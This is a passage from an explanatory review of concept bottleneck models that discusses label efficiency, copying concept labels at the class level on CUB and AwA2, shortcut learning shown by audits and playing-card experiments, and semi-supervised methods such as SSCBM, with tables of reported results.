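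*Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wang, Hou and Chen, 2024) reports another learning curve, for a model that processes each labelled concept separately and adds a few unlabelled ones to help with the diagnosis. Wang and colleagues trained the model on shrinking fractions of four medical image datasets and always tested it on the full test sets. The diagnostic scores fell gradually, by 5 to 10%, on the skin images of Derm7pt and SkinCon and on CT scans of lung nodules. On the lung nodules, they fell only slightly until 30% of the training data remained, but dropped sharply at 10%. The scores fell faster on the fourth dataset, which has only 254 breast ultrasound images. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model is robust above about 200 fully annotated samples.

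The figure of 200 is not a reliable guide to how many labels a concept needs, although it fits two of the datasets. With five-fold cross-validation, a tenth of the lung data is about 210 nodules, and the entire breast training set is about 200 images. But the curves show only performance on the diagnosis, which the unlabelled concepts can support even if the labelled ones get worse. Removing an image also removed its diagnosis, so the experiment can't separate the effects of losing concept labels and losing task labels. Also, if a concept is present in only 2% of images, 200 images would contain only about four positive examples.

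A concept can need fewer labels when a pretrained model already represents it well. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) reports on linear probes that detect environmental, social and governance themes in text from the internal activity of four language models. With 100 labels, the probes matched or beat a competing method trained on 1,000 labels in 7 of 12 combinations of model and theme, although three of these wins were within the usual variation between runs. With 250 labels, they did so in 9.

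### When labels only have to supply names

Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, offer a theory of why so few labels might be enough. Suppose computer-drawn scenes vary only in the object's position, its colour and the direction of the light, and an algorithm has learned from unlabelled scenes to summarise each scene by a few numbers, each depending on only one of these factors. Nobody knows which number stands for colour, or on what scale. Labels are then needed only to match each number to a name and convert its scale, which is much easier than learning to recognise colour from pixels.

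Formally, hidden factors G₁ to G_d produce the image x = f(G), possibly with added noise, and f is invertible. An unsupervised method recovers variables M₁ to M_d that equal the factors except for their order and a separate transformation of each. Fokkema and colleagues assume that this recovery is perfect and that the human concepts C₁ to C_d are the same factors, again up to order and transformation. Each concept then depends on exactly one learned variable:

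Cᵢ = Tᵢ(M_π(i)) + noise

where π gives the matching between concepts and variables. The simpler of their two estimators describes each variable by p features, such as the variable itself or a set of curves, and assumes that Tᵢ is a weighted sum of them. It chooses the weights β for concept i by minimising

(1/n) · ‖Cᵢ − Φβ‖² + λ√p · Σⱼ ‖βʲ‖

Here n is the number of labelled examples, Φ contains the features of all the variables, and βʲ is the group of weights for variable j. The parameter λ now sets the strength of the penalty, which tends to reduce whole groups to zero, so that only the relevant variable keeps a large weight. After fitting the weights for every concept, the estimator chooses the one-to-one matching with the largest total weight, so no two concepts are matched to the same variable.

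The guarantee also requires that different variables be almost uncorrelated. With one feature per variable, every correlation must be below 1/14, or about 0.07. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the estimated weights are then within a distance E of the true ones, with probability at least 1 − δ/d for each concept, when

n ≥ 64c²σ² · (p + √(8p log(d/δ)) + 8 log(d/δ)) / E²

where c is close to 1 for negligible correlations and grows without limit as they approach the 1/14 ceiling. The matching is correct if E is at most half the size of the true weights.

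The required number of examples, n, grows only logarithmically with the number of concepts, d. With p = 1 and δ = 0.05, going from 10 concepts to 1,000 raises n by about 80%. But each example must be labelled for every concept, so the total number of concept labels still rises about 180-fold. The formula is too conservative for planning how many labels to collect. With true weights of size 1 and σ = 0.5, it requires about 3,200 examples to match ten uncorrelated variables, and over 60,000 if correlations of up to 1/28 are possible. Fokkema and colleagues also offer a more flexible estimator for transformations of unknown shape, but they prove only that its matching becomes correct as the number of examples grows without limit.

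In experiments, the estimators needed far fewer labels. The table shows results for the simplest linear version on two synthetic benchmarks: a time series with ten hidden variables and rendered images of 3D objects. The methods DMS-VAE, iVAE and CITRIS-VAE learned the variables. R² measures how well the matched variables predict the true factors, where 1 is perfect and a negative value is worse than always predicting the average.

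| Benchmark and method | Wrong matches at 10 / 100 / 1,000 / 10,000 examples | R² at 10 / 100 / 1,000 / 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Time series, DMS-VAE | 3 / 0 / 0 / 0% | 0.56 / 0.77 / 0.77 / 0.77 |
| Time series, iVAE | 56 / 20 / 2 / 0% | −0.10 / 0.25 / 0.27 / 0.28 |
| 3D images, CITRIS-VAE | 49 / 3 / 0 / 0% | −0.35 / 0.38 / 0.43 / 0.44 |
| 3D images, iVAE | 45 / 0 / 0 / 0% | −0.20 / 0.43 / 0.47 / 0.48 |

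In three of the four rows, 100 examples were enough to match nearly every concept. But correctly matched concepts were not always accurate. On the time series with iVAE, no estimator's R² exceeded 0.31, even with 10,000 examples, because the learned variables did not separate the factors well enough. On the 3D images, the linear estimator caused part of the shortfall, since a neural network trained on the same iVAE variables reached 0.74, though it took about 100 times as much computation. When accuracy stops improving between 100 and 1,000 labels, a better representation or a more flexible estimator is likely to help more than further labelling.

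### Separating concepts by comparing classes

The theory requires a representation that already separates the factors. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) investigates when class labels, which a CBM project already has, could provide one. It makes no assumptions about the kind of concept or the form of the function that turns concepts into images.

Zheng and colleagues' basic result compares two classes. Suppose sharks are associated with "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and turtles with "shell" and "ocean". Under the theorem's conditions, a model can separate the concepts found only in sharks from all the turtle concepts, and vice versa. This comparison does not separate "predator" from "sleek body", but a comparison with another class that has only one of them can. Zheng and colleagues prove that when the classes are diverse enough, a model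 can recover every concept that varies with class, up to order and a transformation of each. When the classes are less diverse, the guarantee still covers the concepts that the available comparisons can separate.

This result depends on a preference for few links between classes and concepts, because a species classifier works equally well if one replaces "red wing" and "curved beak" with their sum and difference. If red wings depend on species A and B, and curved beaks on B and C, there are four links. The sum and the difference each depend on all three species, which makes six links, so the preference excludes them. An ordinary CBM has no such preference. The proof also assumes unlimited data and a model that reproduces the full distribution of images in each class, so it doesn't establish how many photographs one would need. The recovered concepts have no names, so someone still has to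 label examples to match them to human concepts.

Several of the assumptions behind both theories fail on ordinary concept tables:

- **The image must determine the factors.** A branch that hides the tail makes this impossible.
- **The factors are continuous.** Most CBM concepts are yes-or-no judgements, and these discard information about the underlying factor. A rare concept also remains rare, so 100 random labels may still contain no positive to match.
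- **Zheng and colleagues assume that concepts are independent within a class.** In a species with red males and brown females, a red belly and a red wing occur together even among birds of the same species.
- **Fokkema and colleagues' guarantee allows almost no correlation between variables.** Their estimators tolerated much stronger correlations in simulations, but the guarantee does not cover those cases.
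- **The human concepts must correspond to the hidden factors.** Fokkema and colleagues extend their result to concepts that depend on a group of variables, but a dermatologist's "atypical pigment network" need not correspond to any group that an unsupervised method finds.

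## Labelling each class once instead of each example

To label classes instead of examples, a labeller fills in a table with one row per class and one column per concept, and a program copies each row to all the examples of that class. If A(y, j) is the entry for class y and concept j, the concept label of example i is

cᵢⱼ = A(yᵢ, j)

where yᵢ is the example's task label. A CBM needs the task labels anyway, so the table is the only extra work.

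The entries can come from an expert, a reference work such as a field guide, or a majority vote over photographs that people have already labelled. Field guides suit birds particularly well because Wah and colleagues took CUB's attributes from an online tool for identifying species.

A class table can be reused for new photographs of the same classes. *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) introduced AwA2 to replace an older dataset whose images were not publicly available. The researchers collected 37,322 new photographs of the same 50 animal classes and reused the old table of 85 attributes, so they didn't have to label any photograph for concepts. The table has a yes-or-no version and a continuous version, which gives how strongly each animal is associated with each attribute. *Tight Lower Bounds on Worst-Case Guarantees for Zero-Shot Learning with Attributes* (2022) rescales these strengths and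 treats each one as the probability that an animal of that class has the attribute.

### Majority voting on CUB

Koh and colleagues made their class table for CUB from the existing photograph labels. For example, if more than half of the crows had the label "black wing", they gave that label to every crow. After this majority vote, they dropped the concepts present in fewer than 10 species, which reduced the number of concepts from 312 to 112. They did this to clean up the crowdworkers' noisy labels, and they acknowledge exceptions where parts of a bird are hidden or where males, females and young birds of a species look different.

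Voting helps remove random mistakes. Suppose every bird of a species has a given concept, and each worker independently recognises it 80% of the time. A majority vote is then right 90% of the time over three photographs, 94% over five, and 98% over nine. Someone without a field guide could therefore get a fairly reliable table by labelling a handful of photographs per class.

However, a vote cannot correct mistakes that many workers share. If grass hides the legs in most photographs of a species, most workers may answer "absent" whatever colour the legs are. Similar answers can also split the vote. If 45% of workers choose "rufous" for a belly and 40% choose "red", neither has a majority, so the bird gets neither label even though its belly is obviously reddish.

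Class-level labels are still standard in research on CBMs. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), for example, uses them for both CUB and AwA2.

### Counting the judgements

The table below compares how many concept labels different plans require. CUB has about 4,800 training photographs once the validation and test sets are removed.

| Plan | Calculation | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
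| CUB, class table | 200 × 112 | 22,400 |
| CUB, 340 fully labelled photographs | 340 × 112 | 38,080 |
| CUB, vote over five photographs per species | 1,000 × 112 | 112,000 |
| CUB, every training photograph | 4,800 × 112 | 537,600 |
| AwA2, class table | 50 × 85 | 4,250 |
| AwA2, every photograph | 37,322 × 85 | 3,172,370 |

Using a class table divides the number of judgements by the average number of examples per class, which is 24 for CUB's training set and 746 for AwA2. On CUB, filling in the complete class table takes fewer judgements than labelling the 340 photographs used in the scarce-label experiment of *Concepts Worth Having*.

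However, labelling a class may not take the same time as labelling an image. A crowdworker can see whether the wing in a photograph is black, but filling in a row of the class table requires knowing the species or looking it up. Looking up a bird species is quick. A specialist may take longer to decide what is typical of a rare disease than to describe one image, but has to do it only once.

A class table does not work for some tasks. In the knee X-ray task, two knees with the same severity grade can have different findings, so a single row per grade would be wrong for many knees. Koh and colleagues used instance-level labels for this task.

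### One labelled photograph per class

Class-level labels also affect how to interpret experiments on label scarcity. If all photographs of a species have the same concept labels and the species of each photograph is known, one fully labelled photograph per species determines every concept label in the dataset. In CUB, that is 200 photographs, or about 4% of the training set. Hiding 90% of the concept labels in such data therefore removes very little information, because a program can restore nearly all of them by copying from other photographs of the same species.

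Suppose a researcher picks a random share r of the photographs to keep their concept labels, and a class has m photographs. The chance that at least one of them keeps its labels is

1 − (1 − r)ᵐ

The next table gives this chance for a CUB species with 24 training photographs and an AwA2 animal with 746. The same formula applies if the researcher keeps random cells instead of whole photographs, because each concept then has m chances to keep a label in each class.

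| Share labelled | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 71% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 92% | almost 100% |
| 20% | 99.5% | almost 100% |

With 10% of the labels, copying would therefore recover about 92% of CUB's class table, or all of it if the researcher makes sure the labelled part includes every species. On AwA2, even 1% of the labels is enough for a typical animal, but the rarest, the mole, has only 100 photographs and would have a 37% chance of keeping no labels.

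A model does not necessarily exploit this. A plain CBM trained with a masked loss skips the blank cells, so it can still lose accuracy when labels are hidden. But a new method that does well with 10% of the labels may have learned little more than to recognise the species and reproduce the matching row. Researchers should compare any such method with direct copying, including semi-supervised methods such as SSCBM, which was tested on CUB and AwA2.

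The argument weakens if the unlabelled photographs also lack task labels, because the program then has no species label to determine which row to copy. Even so, identifying the species takes one judgement per photograph instead of 112. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that each species in this version of CUB has its own combination of concepts. Identifying the species therefore gives all its concepts, and predicting all the concepts correctly identifies the species.

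A harder test would hide the concept labels of entire species. Keeping the labels of only 20 of the 200 species would leave 2,240 independent judgements, and no program could restore the rest by copying. Alternatively, researchers can use instance-level labels, where another photograph of the same species provides only partial evidence about a missing label.

### How well the copied labels match the photographs

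The 82% agreement between CUB's two sets of labels comes from the audit by Saralajew and colleagues. For each photograph and each of the 112 concepts, they checked whether the original worker's answer matched the label copied from the class table. Workers had also rated their certainty from 1, for a feature that was not visible, to 4, for "definitely". Keeping only answers rated 4 removed almost half the comparisons but raised agreement only to about 84%, so hesitant answers do not explain most of the disagreement.

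The 82% agreement between workers and the class table is high partly because most concepts are absent. In about 64% of the disagreements, the worker marked a concept as present and the class table listed it as absent. If about 20% of the class labels are "present", in line with CUB's base rate, workers contradicted roughly a third of the "present" labels and a seventh of the "absent" ones. Treating one set of labels as predictions of the other would give an F1 score of only about 0.6.

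Saralajew and colleagues attribute the mismatch to hidden body parts, variation within a species that the vote removes, and workers' mistakes. Hidden parts probably matter most for the "present" labels that workers contradicted. They cannot explain the larger group of disagreements, where a worker marked a concept that the class table lacks. Those could come from a minority of birds with different plumage, from split votes or from errors. In one of the audit's examples, a worker marked body and tail concepts although the photograph shows only the head.

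A model that answered every question as the worker did would score 82% against the class labels. Saralajew and colleagues therefore argue that a much higher score requires predicting what is typical of the species, including features that the photograph does not show. CBMs trained on class labels score about 95%. A model can reach that score without inspecting individual features, because it could identify the species and look up its concept labels in the class table. If it identified the species correctly in 75% of photographs, and its wrong answers shared 80% of their concept labels with the right species, its concept accuracy would be 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.80, or 95%.

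But the labels from individual photographs are themselves noisy, so 82% is not a firm upper limit. A model that detected a black wing where the worker wrongly ticked "brown" could match the class label without using any cues to the species. The audit also measured the following concept accuracies for models tested on the kind of label they had not trained on.

| Model and training labels | Accuracy against class labels | Accuracy against photograph labels |
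|---|---|---|
| CBM, class labels | 94.6% | 81.1% |
| CBM, photograph labels | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| CEM, class labels | 94.9% | 81.2% |
| CEM, photograph labels | 84.1% | 79.8% |

Models trained on photograph labels agreed better with the class labels than with photograph labels. Learning from thousands of noisy answers may average out random mistakes, as voting does, although the models could also have picked up cues to the species. Models trained on class labels predicted the workers' answers slightly better than models trained on such answers did. Judged only by average accuracy, labelling each class once therefore worked no worse here than labelling each photograph.

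The difference appears in which part of the photograph a score depends on. To measure this, Saralajew and colleagues built a model that computes each concept score from 33-by-33-pixel patches of a 224-by-224-pixel image. They found the highest-scoring patch for each concept and checked whether its centre was within about 34 pixels of the right body part. They counted only cases where the part was visible and the model correctly predicted the concept as present.

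| Body part | Patch near the right part, class labels | Patch near the right part, photograph labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Legs | 3% | 4% |

When trained on class labels, the model often used the head to predict concepts about the rest of the bird. The head is a good guide to the species, and every photograph of a species has the same labels, so nothing in training discourages this. Labelling each photograph separately reduced the problem but did not solve it, especially for tails and legs. When the problem occurs, a person who looks at the tail and corrects "striped tail" is changing a score that the model derived from the head.

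The patch experiment used a purpose-built model, but a test on a CEM trained on class labels suggests the same conclusion. Blurring the body part that a concept refers to lowered the concept's probability by only 0.034 on average, and blurring a random area lowered it by about half as much. However, blurring the relevant part changed the CEM's predicted species in 19% of cases.

The audit also trained classifiers to identify the species from the workers' concept answers alone, and the best reached 37.5% accuracy. The same task is trivial with the class table because every species has a unique row. Copying a class's concept labels to each of its photographs can therefore make a list of concepts seem sufficient for a task when the features people marked in each photograph are not. Workers' mistakes again explain some of the gap.

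### Concepts that always appear together

On CUB, it is hard to separate the effect of wrong labels from the effect of giving a whole class the same labels. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using generated pictures of playing cards. Each picture shows three cards. The concepts are the individual cards, and the task is to name the type of hand in three-card poker. Every concept label is correct, and every card marked as present is visible.

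They made three sets of 10,000 pictures. One draws three cards at random from a full pack. Another also uses all 52 cards but has equal numbers of each type of hand, so some cards occur together more often. The class-level set uses only 11 cards and always shows the same three for each type of hand:

| Hand | Cards |
|---|---|
| Straight flush | 2♥, 3♥, 4♥ |
| Three of a kind | 4♣, 4♦, 4♠ |
| Straight | 3♥, 4♣, 5♦ |
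| Flush | 4♦, 6♦, 9♦ |
| Pair | 5♣, 5♦, 10♥ |
| High card | 4♠, 5♦, 10♥ |

CBMs trained on each set predicted the cards with over 99.9% accuracy. To find which pixels these predictions depended on, Furby and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a network's output back through its layers and assigns each part of the image a share of the result. For the two sets with varied hands, 70 to 80% of the positive relevance on the three cards typically fell on the correct one. For a network trained without concept labels, the share was 30 to 40%, about what would be expected if the network didn't distinguish between the cards.

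For the class-level set, most cards had a low share. The 2♥ and the 4♥ show why. They appear only in the straight flush, so they are always present or absent together. A model that detects only the 2♥ and reports both cards would make no mistakes in training, even with more pictures of the same six hands. The 6♦ and 9♦ also always appear together.

The model did learn to use the right card to predict the 4♣ and the 4♠. Each appears in two hands that have no other card in common, so the card is the simplest thing to detect in both. The 5♣ also had a high share, but the model used that card to predict the 5♦ and 10♥ as well, so the high share doesn't mean the model had learned to tell the three apart.

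However, appearing in a different set of hands from every other card was not enough for a card to be learned properly. Like the 4♣, the 4♦ appears in two hands that have no other card in common, but Furby and colleagues do not list the 4♦ among the cards the model learned properly. With class-level labels, a model can always recognise the hand from some other clue and then give the right answer for all of its cards. Varied combinations make the real feature easier to learn, but they can't rule out this shortcut because no training example contradicts it.

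A second experiment used CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays with labels for findings such as a fracture or an enlarged heart. Furby and colleagues made class-level versions of the dataset by keeping only X-rays with the most common combination of three, four or five findings. Models trained on these versions highlighted much the same area for every finding that was present, whereas the model trained on varied combinations highlighted different areas. This evidence is weaker because some of the training labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports, were wrong, and the class-level models had a concept accuracy of only 58 to 64%. When the researchers compared the highlighted areas with radiologists' outlines, training on varied combinations gave better results for most findings but worse ones for lung opacity.

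### Checking whether a concept can be copied

It makes sense to decide separately for each concept whether to copy its label from the class to every image. Labels for "curved beak" can come from a class table while people label "red belly" photograph by photograph. A concept is suitable for copying if it is constant within each class, is visible in nearly every image, and appears with different combinations of other concepts.

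Someone who knows the classes can often immediately rule out concepts that vary within a class, such as plumage colours in species where males and females differ. For each remaining concept, a labeller can check 60 random photographs that have a copied "present" label. If none of the labels is wrong, the true error rate is probably below 5%, since a higher rate would produce at least one error about 95% of the time. Doing this for all 112 concepts would take 6,720 judgements, less than a third of the number in the class table. The "absent" labels need their own sample, because they account for most of the disagreements on CUB.

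The audit found that fine details of shape and features of the tail were hidden more often than overall colour or size, and agreement was lower for them. Some concepts cannot be seen at all, such as AwA2's "fierce" and "solitary", which a photograph of one animal standing in a field doesn't establish. A model can predict these only by recognising the animal, so a user will not find visual evidence for them.

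A program can compare the concept columns of the class table before anyone labels a photograph. If two columns are identical, class-level labels cannot teach a model to separate the concepts. If they differ in only one or two classes, training does little to make the model learn both. Koh and colleagues kept only concepts present in at least 10 species. They did this to remove rare concepts, but it also makes such overlaps less likely.

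Even when the labels pass these checks, the model can still predict a correctly labelled concept from the wrong part of the image. For this reason, Furby and colleagues recommend instance-level labels where possible, although their experiments include cards that a model learned correctly from class-level labels.

### Repairing a class table

If the only problem is that features are sometimes hidden, one can keep the class table and record which parts are visible in each photograph. CUB already has these visibility marks for 15 body parts. One mark for the tail covers all the tail concepts, so each photograph needs 15 judgements instead of 112. For 4,800 photographs, the marks and the class table would take 94,400 judgements, about 18% of the number needed to label every concept in every photograph. Koh and colleagues used the visibility marks to simulate realistic corrections at test time,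 but did not use them in training.

The correct label for a hidden part depends on what the concept means. If "red belly" describes the bird, the label should be left blank so that a masked loss skips it. If it means that a red belly is visible in the photograph, the label should be "absent". Koh and colleagues used the second meaning when they simulated corrections, setting all concepts for hidden parts to 0. A model trained on unmodified class labels has learned something closer to the first meaning, so anyone correcting it needs to know which meaning applies.

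One can also remove the problematic photographs. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) did this in a user study with two species of sparrow. It used six concepts on which the species differ, avoiding those on which people might disagree, such as the main colour of the body, and showed participants only photographs in which all the relevant body parts were clearly visible. Selecting photographs this way works for a small test set, but in training it would discard many photographs and leave the model poorly trained for birds partly hidden by branches.

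A pretrained vision-language model (VLM) can do some of the work of checking whether a class's attributes appear in each photograph. AwA2 has no attribute labels for individual photographs, so *VL-Taboo* (2022) used VLMs to measure how well each attribute of an animal matched each photograph. It kept only attributes whose similarity exceeded a cut-off, chosen to leave about 20 per animal on average. This selection takes little effort, but it depends on how well the VLM recognises each attribute.

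If the examples in a class vary, the table can have more than one row for that class. A species whose males and females look different can have a row for each, provided someone records the sex of every bird. Even if all 200 species needed two rows, this would take 44,800 judgements for the table and 4,800 for the sexes, less than a tenth of the number needed to label every example separately. The sex of some birds will be impossible to tell from a photograph, and their labels can stay blank wherever the two rows differ.

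A simpler but more limited option is to replace "present" with the share of the class that has the concept. If 60% of a species have a red belly, a target of 0.6 keeps the model from being certain that every bird of that species has one, but only labels for individual photographs can show which birds do.

Testing still requires some instance-level labels, because a model that has learned only to recognise species can score very well against class-level labels. A better test set would include photographs in which parts of the bird are hidden, and birds that are unusual for their species, because recognising the species and looking at the feature give different answers in those cases.

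## Spreading a few labels to unlabelled examples

A class table helps little when concepts vary within a class, as they do among knees with the same severity grade. Another way to save work is to label a small share of the examples and let an algorithm infer pseudo-labels for the rest. Most such algorithms rely on similarity. If an unlabelled photograph closely resembles three labelled ones that all show a red belly, it probably shows one too. Each labelled example then supplies labels for many others, so any mistake in its labels spreads to them too.

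### Early methods

*Now You See Me (CME)* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to concepts the year CBMs got their name. CME (Concept-based Model Extraction) starts from a network that already performs the task and builds a concept model that imitates it. It trains a separate small classifier for each concept at each layer, which predicts the concept from that layer's activity. For each concept, it keeps the layer whose classifier has the lowest error. It then trains a decision tree or a logistic regression to predict the task label from the predicted concepts.

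In one of their two experiments, the small classifiers used label spreading, which links examples with similar activity and repeatedly updates their labels:

F ← αSF + (1 − α)Y

Here Y contains the human labels, with zeros for the unlabelled examples, and F contains the current estimates. S contains the similarities between examples, scaled to keep the totals stable, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much each example's estimate depends on its neighbours. Estimates also spread from unlabelled examples, so a label can reach an image that isn't similar to any labelled image through a chain of similar images.

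Kazhdan and colleagues tried this on dSprites, a set of computer-drawn images of simple shapes that vary in size, rotation and position, and found that 100 labelled images were enough. With a network trained to recognise shape, CME predicted the shape accurately but did poorly on concepts that the task didn't require. This suited their purpose of finding out what the network had learned, but it limits the method's use for saving labels, because labels spread well only if the network's representation preserves the concept.

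Label spreading worked less well on CUB. Kazhdan and colleagues instead used logistic regression, which learns only from the labelled photographs, because it gave better results. They also needed 15 labelled photographs per species, or 3,000 in total, which is at least half of the training photographs. The average concept F1 was 86.3%, compared with 92% for a CBM with all the labels. A quarter of the test photographs had at least four concepts wrong, and species accuracy was 70.8%, compared with 75.7% for the CBM.

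Wrong pseudo-labels are a particular problem for CBMs, because users read and correct the concepts the model learned from them. In *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bae, Shin and Lee (2023) extended standard semi-supervised learning, which trains on labelled and unlabelled examples together, with a way to limit the effect of wrong pseudo-labels. They report that a handful of concept labels can be enough to keep predictions accurate, but accurate predictions are only weak evidence that the concepts are accurate.

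### How SSCBM infers a label

*Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, a 2025 conference paper by Hu, Huang and colleagues, proposes a method that infers each missing concept label in two ways and trains the model to make the two answers agree. The model, SSCBM, is a concept embedding model (CEM). Every training photograph has a task label, but only a small share have concept labels.

The first answer comes from similar photographs. An image encoder Ω turns each photograph into an embedding, and the distance between an unlabelled photograph x and a labelled photograph xⱼ is one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

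dⱼ = 1 − Ω(x)·Ω(xⱼ) / (‖Ω(x)‖ ‖Ω(xⱼ)‖)

The method takes the k nearest labelled photographs and gives each a weight proportional to the reciprocal of its distance. The pseudo-label for a concept is the weighted average of the neighbours' labels:

wⱼ = (1/dⱼ) / Σₗ(1/dₗ),  ĉ_img = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ

Suppose the three nearest photographs are at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and their labels for "red belly" are 1, 0 and 1. The reciprocals are 10, 5 and 2.5, which add up to 17.5, so the weights are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. The pseudo-label is 0.57 + 0.14, or 0.71.

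This number looks like a probability, but it doesn't depend on how far away the neighbours are overall, so doubling all three distances leaves it at 0.71. If every neighbour has the same label, the pseudo-label is exactly 0 or 1, even when none of them looks much like the photograph. A Gaussian process, by contrast, gives higher uncertainty far from the labelled examples. Rare concepts are also a problem, because if no labelled photograph shows a crested head, every pseudo-label for that concept is 0, which is the same as marking every missing label "absent".

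The second answer comes from comparing the concept's vector with each part of the photograph. The encoder also produces a feature map, a grid with a vector Vₚq at each position. The cosine similarity between Vₚq and the vector ĉᵢ for concept i gives a heatmap, whose average is the concept's score:

sᵢ = (1/PQ) · Σₚ Σq cos(ĉᵢ, Vₚq)

where P and Q are the height and width of the grid. If sᵢ is above a threshold, the heatmap label ĉ_align is 1, and otherwise it is 0. Hu and colleagues introduced this step because models trained on neighbour labels alone often based a concept on an irrelevant part of the image.

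Averaging over the whole grid limits how well the step can correct this. Suppose a beak covers 3 of 100 positions, matches its concept vector perfectly there, and has a similarity of 0.5 everywhere else. The average is 0.515, so a threshold of 0.6 would mark the beak as absent. A vector that matches the whole scene moderately well can score higher than one that matches only the right part.

The alignment loss is the cross-entropy between the two answers, and the full objective is

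L = L_task + λ₁ · L_concept + λ₂ · L_align

L_task is computed on all the photographs, L_concept only on those with concept labels, and L_align only on those without. Hu and colleagues set λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 0.1, so a disagreement between the two pseudo-labels is penalised much less than an error on a human label.

The alignment loss, as written, could not train the model. A thresholded label does not change when the score moves slightly, so the loss gives a zero gradient. A working version has to use the score itself or a smooth approximation of the threshold.

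### Results on four datasets

Hu and colleagues tested SSCBM on CUB, AwA2, Derm7pt and WBCatt, a set of 10,298 microscope images of white blood cells. The next table compares a CEM trained with every concept label to SSCBM trained with concept labels on 10% of the images.

| Dataset | Concept accuracy, CEM → SSCBM | Task accuracy, CEM → SSCBM |
|---|---|---|
| CUB | 96.4% → 90.9% | 79.8% → 67.7% |
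| AwA2 | 95.9% → 96.5% | 87.0% → 89.8% |
| WBCatt | 95.3% → 94.0% | 99.7% → 99.7% |
| Derm7pt | 77.2% → 73.7% | 75.9% → 70.1% |

Hu and colleagues summarise these results as average losses of 2.44 points of concept accuracy and 3.93 points of task accuracy, compared with the best fully supervised model. The concept figure is the average gap to the CEM. The task figure doesn't follow from their results, where the average gap is 3.79 points to the CEM and 4.22 points to the better of the CEM and a plain CBM on each dataset.

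Task accuracy on CUB also fell by 12 points, a loss that is harder to see in the averages because the gain on AwA2 and the tie on WBCatt partly offset it. The tie on WBCatt is weak evidence about task accuracy, since nearly every concept model in the experiment identified the cell type with over 99% accuracy. Concept accuracy on CUB fell by only 5.5 points, but the share of wrong concept predictions more than doubled, from 3.6% to 9.1%.

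The researchers also varied the number of labelled images. For a fair comparison, they gave a plain CBM and a CEM the same neighbour labels as SSCBM. Each cell of the following table gives the accuracy, in percent, with one labelled image per class and then with 5, 10, 15 and 20% of the training images labelled.

| Dataset and model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, CBM | 83.1 / 84.5 / 85.0 / 85.5 / 86.7 | 5.5 / 8.4 / 9.8 / 10.0 / 16.4 |
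| CUB, CEM | 82.4 / 83.7 / 84.0 / 84.3 / 86.8 | 59.4 / 62.2 / 63.1 / 64.1 / 67.6 |
| CUB, SSCBM | 89.0 / 90.0 / 90.9 / 91.5 / 92.1 | 66.7 / 67.4 / 67.7 / 68.4 / 70.1 |
| AwA2, CBM | 71.3 / 77.2 / 80.5 / 83.5 / 85.8 | 90.9 / 91.1 / 91.0 / 91.0 / 91.1 |
| AwA2, CEM | 65.6 / 68.3 / 70.0 / 72.1 / 72.1 | 84.4 / 85.0 / 85.5 / 86.6 / 86.6 |
| AwA2, SSCBM | 85.1 / 95.4 / 96.5 / 96.8 / 96.8 | 89.0 / 89.4 / 89.8 / 90.5 / 90.4 |
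| WBCatt, CBM | 79.1 / 81.1 / 85.5 / 85.4 / 87.1 | 99.4 / 99.5 / 99.3 / 99.7 / 99.7 |
| WBCatt, CEM | 70.3 / 73.8 / 72.3 / 72.7 / 74.1 | 98.6 / 99.5 / 99.3 / 99.6 / 99.5 |
| WBCatt, SSCBM | 91.5 / 93.5 / 94.0 / 94.4 / 94.4 | 99.1 / 99.6 / 99.7 / 99.7 / 99.7 |
| Derm7pt, CBM | 59.9 / 65.4 / 68.8 / 66.1 / 70.3 | 56.0 / 57.5 / 55.7 / 59.8 / 60.4 |
| Derm7pt, CEM | 62.8 / 67.9 / 72.2 / 66.5 / 73.0 | 66.1 / 67.1 / 66.3 / 67.1 / 66.8 |
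| Derm7pt, SSCBM | 66.6 / 71.0 / 73.7 / 73.9 / 76.5 | 66.8 / 68.8 / 70.1 / 72.6 / 74.6 |

SSCBM has the highest concept accuracy in every setting. Its lead is largest on AwA2 and WBCatt, where it beats the CEM with neighbour labels by about 20 points or more. On Derm7pt, it leads the better of the other two models by 1.4 to 7.4 points.

On CUB and AwA2, however, copying labels by class would do better than SSCBM, since one labelled photograph per class is enough to restore the complete concept table. Copying labels from 200 CUB photographs would therefore match the fully labelled CEM, which reached 96.4% concept accuracy and 79.8% species accuracy. SSCBM reached 89.0% and 66.7% with the same 200 photographs. It requires species labels for all the photographs but does not use them to find neighbours. Hu and colleagues averaged the labels of the two nearest labelled photographs, so with only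 one labelled photograph per species, at least one of the two had to come from another species.

Derm7pt is a more useful test because two lesions with the same diagnosis can differ on the clinical criteria. With labels for 10% of the 413 training images, or about 41, SSCBM scored 3.5 points lower on concept accuracy and 5.8 points lower on diagnostic accuracy than the fully labelled CEM. Doubling the labels brought both figures within about a point of full labelling. These results are encouraging, but the test set has only 395 images.

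SSCBM did not always have the highest task accuracy, although Hu and colleagues state that it outperforms all the baselines. On AwA2, the plain CBM with neighbour labels did better at every ratio. So did LaBo, which generates its concepts with the language model GPT-3 and reached 93.7%. On CUB, Label-free CBM, which also uses GPT-3 and needs no human concept labels, reached 74.3%, higher than SSCBM at any ratio in the table. With a larger image network, SSCBM reached 75.8% with 20% of the labels, but only 68.5% with 15%. Someone who only wants an accurate species classifier therefore has little reason to collect these labels. The GPT-3 methods can't be compared with SSCBM on concept accuracy because they use their own concepts rather than the ones in the dataset.

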